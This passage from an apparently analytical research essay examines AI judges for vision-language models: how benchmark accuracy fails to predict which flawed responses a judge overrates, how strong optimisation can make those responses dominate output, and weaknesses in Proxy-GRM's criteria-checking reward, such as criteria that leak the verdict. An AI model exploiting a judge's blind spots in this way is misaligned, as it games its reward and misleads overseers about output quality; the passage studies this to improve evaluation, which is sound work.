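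This supports testing a judge on the outputs of the model it will train, but it doesn't show that the judge with the lower benchmark score was better overall. The caption labels and the final score both came from the same count of invented objects, an overlap that also weakened Yao and colleagues' result on charts. The advantage also didn't carry over to training. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the captioning model on preference pairs of its own captions, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs, 41.2% with random pairs and 39.0% with pairs picked by one of the earlier judges.

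Benchmark scores still have some value, and a very low one is a good reason to reject a judge. For judges that write out their verdicts, earlier work found a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and how well they picked answers on one difficult test. But we can learn little from a high score about the rare responses that the judge overrates, and strong optimisation can turn those responses into most of the output.

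Judges for image generators show the same mismatch. Li, Fan and colleagues had judges choose one of twelve generated pictures for each prompt, while an object detector checked whether the choice matched the prompt. Random choices passed 76.5% of the time. A small judge trained only on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random, and one trained on verified successes and failures did 5.4 points better. The exponential formula suggests that averaging several scores will help only partly. In the earlier example, suppose a second judge gives 0 to half of the approved errors and agrees with the first on everything else. At $\beta = 0.05$, training on the average would raise the share of correct outcomes from 22% to 35%, but errors approved by both judges would still make up nearly two thirds of the output.

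### Checking the judge's own criteria

Proxy-GRM, the judge that scored 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, takes an image, a question and two responses. It writes a list of criteria, assesses the responses against them and picks the better one. Most judges of this kind are trained only on whether the final choice is right, so the criteria could be written to justify a guess.

Qiu and colleagues therefore added a second model as a check. It receives the criteria and makes its own choice between the responses. The judge's reward is

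$$r = r_{\text{choice}} + r_{\text{check}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where the first two terms are +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, by the judge and by the checking model respectively. The format term is 1 for the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The weak point is that the checking model also sees the image, the question and both responses, so it can often choose correctly however poor the criteria are. If it chooses correctly for every rollout in a group, they all receive the same reward from the check. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the check then gives the judge no training signal for writing criteria.

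Bad criteria can also pass because the judge writes them after seeing both responses, so they can contain its verdict. For example, a criterion might require "a response that identifies the animal as a fox" when only one response does. A description that contains the answer to a known question has the same leak. Even if the criterion is correct, the check then repeats the judge's choice instead of testing its principles.

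The measured benefit is small. These are the accuracies with and without the check:

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.2 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| Check by a model trained on worked examples | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| Check by the same model after further reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| Check by a general model with 3 billion parameters | 72.3 | 84.9 | 76.5 |

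The best check added three points on VL-RewardBench and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, so the gain is about 38 pairs and could be partly luck. With the weakest checking model, accuracy on the third benchmark fell by more than six points, much as a weak judge harmed training in Perception-R1.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the criteria to three other models, which used them to judge the same pairs. All three scored higher on VL-RewardBench with the checked judge's criteria than with the unchecked judge's, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. This is some evidence that the criteria became more useful, but it doesn't rule out the leak, because a verdict hidden in the criteria would help the other models too.

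A stricter version could reward the criteria only when they change the checking model's choice from wrong to right, or have the judge write the criteria before it sees the responses. All of the published results measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so a more important missing experiment is to train a vision-language model against Proxy-GRM and see what it learns to exploit.
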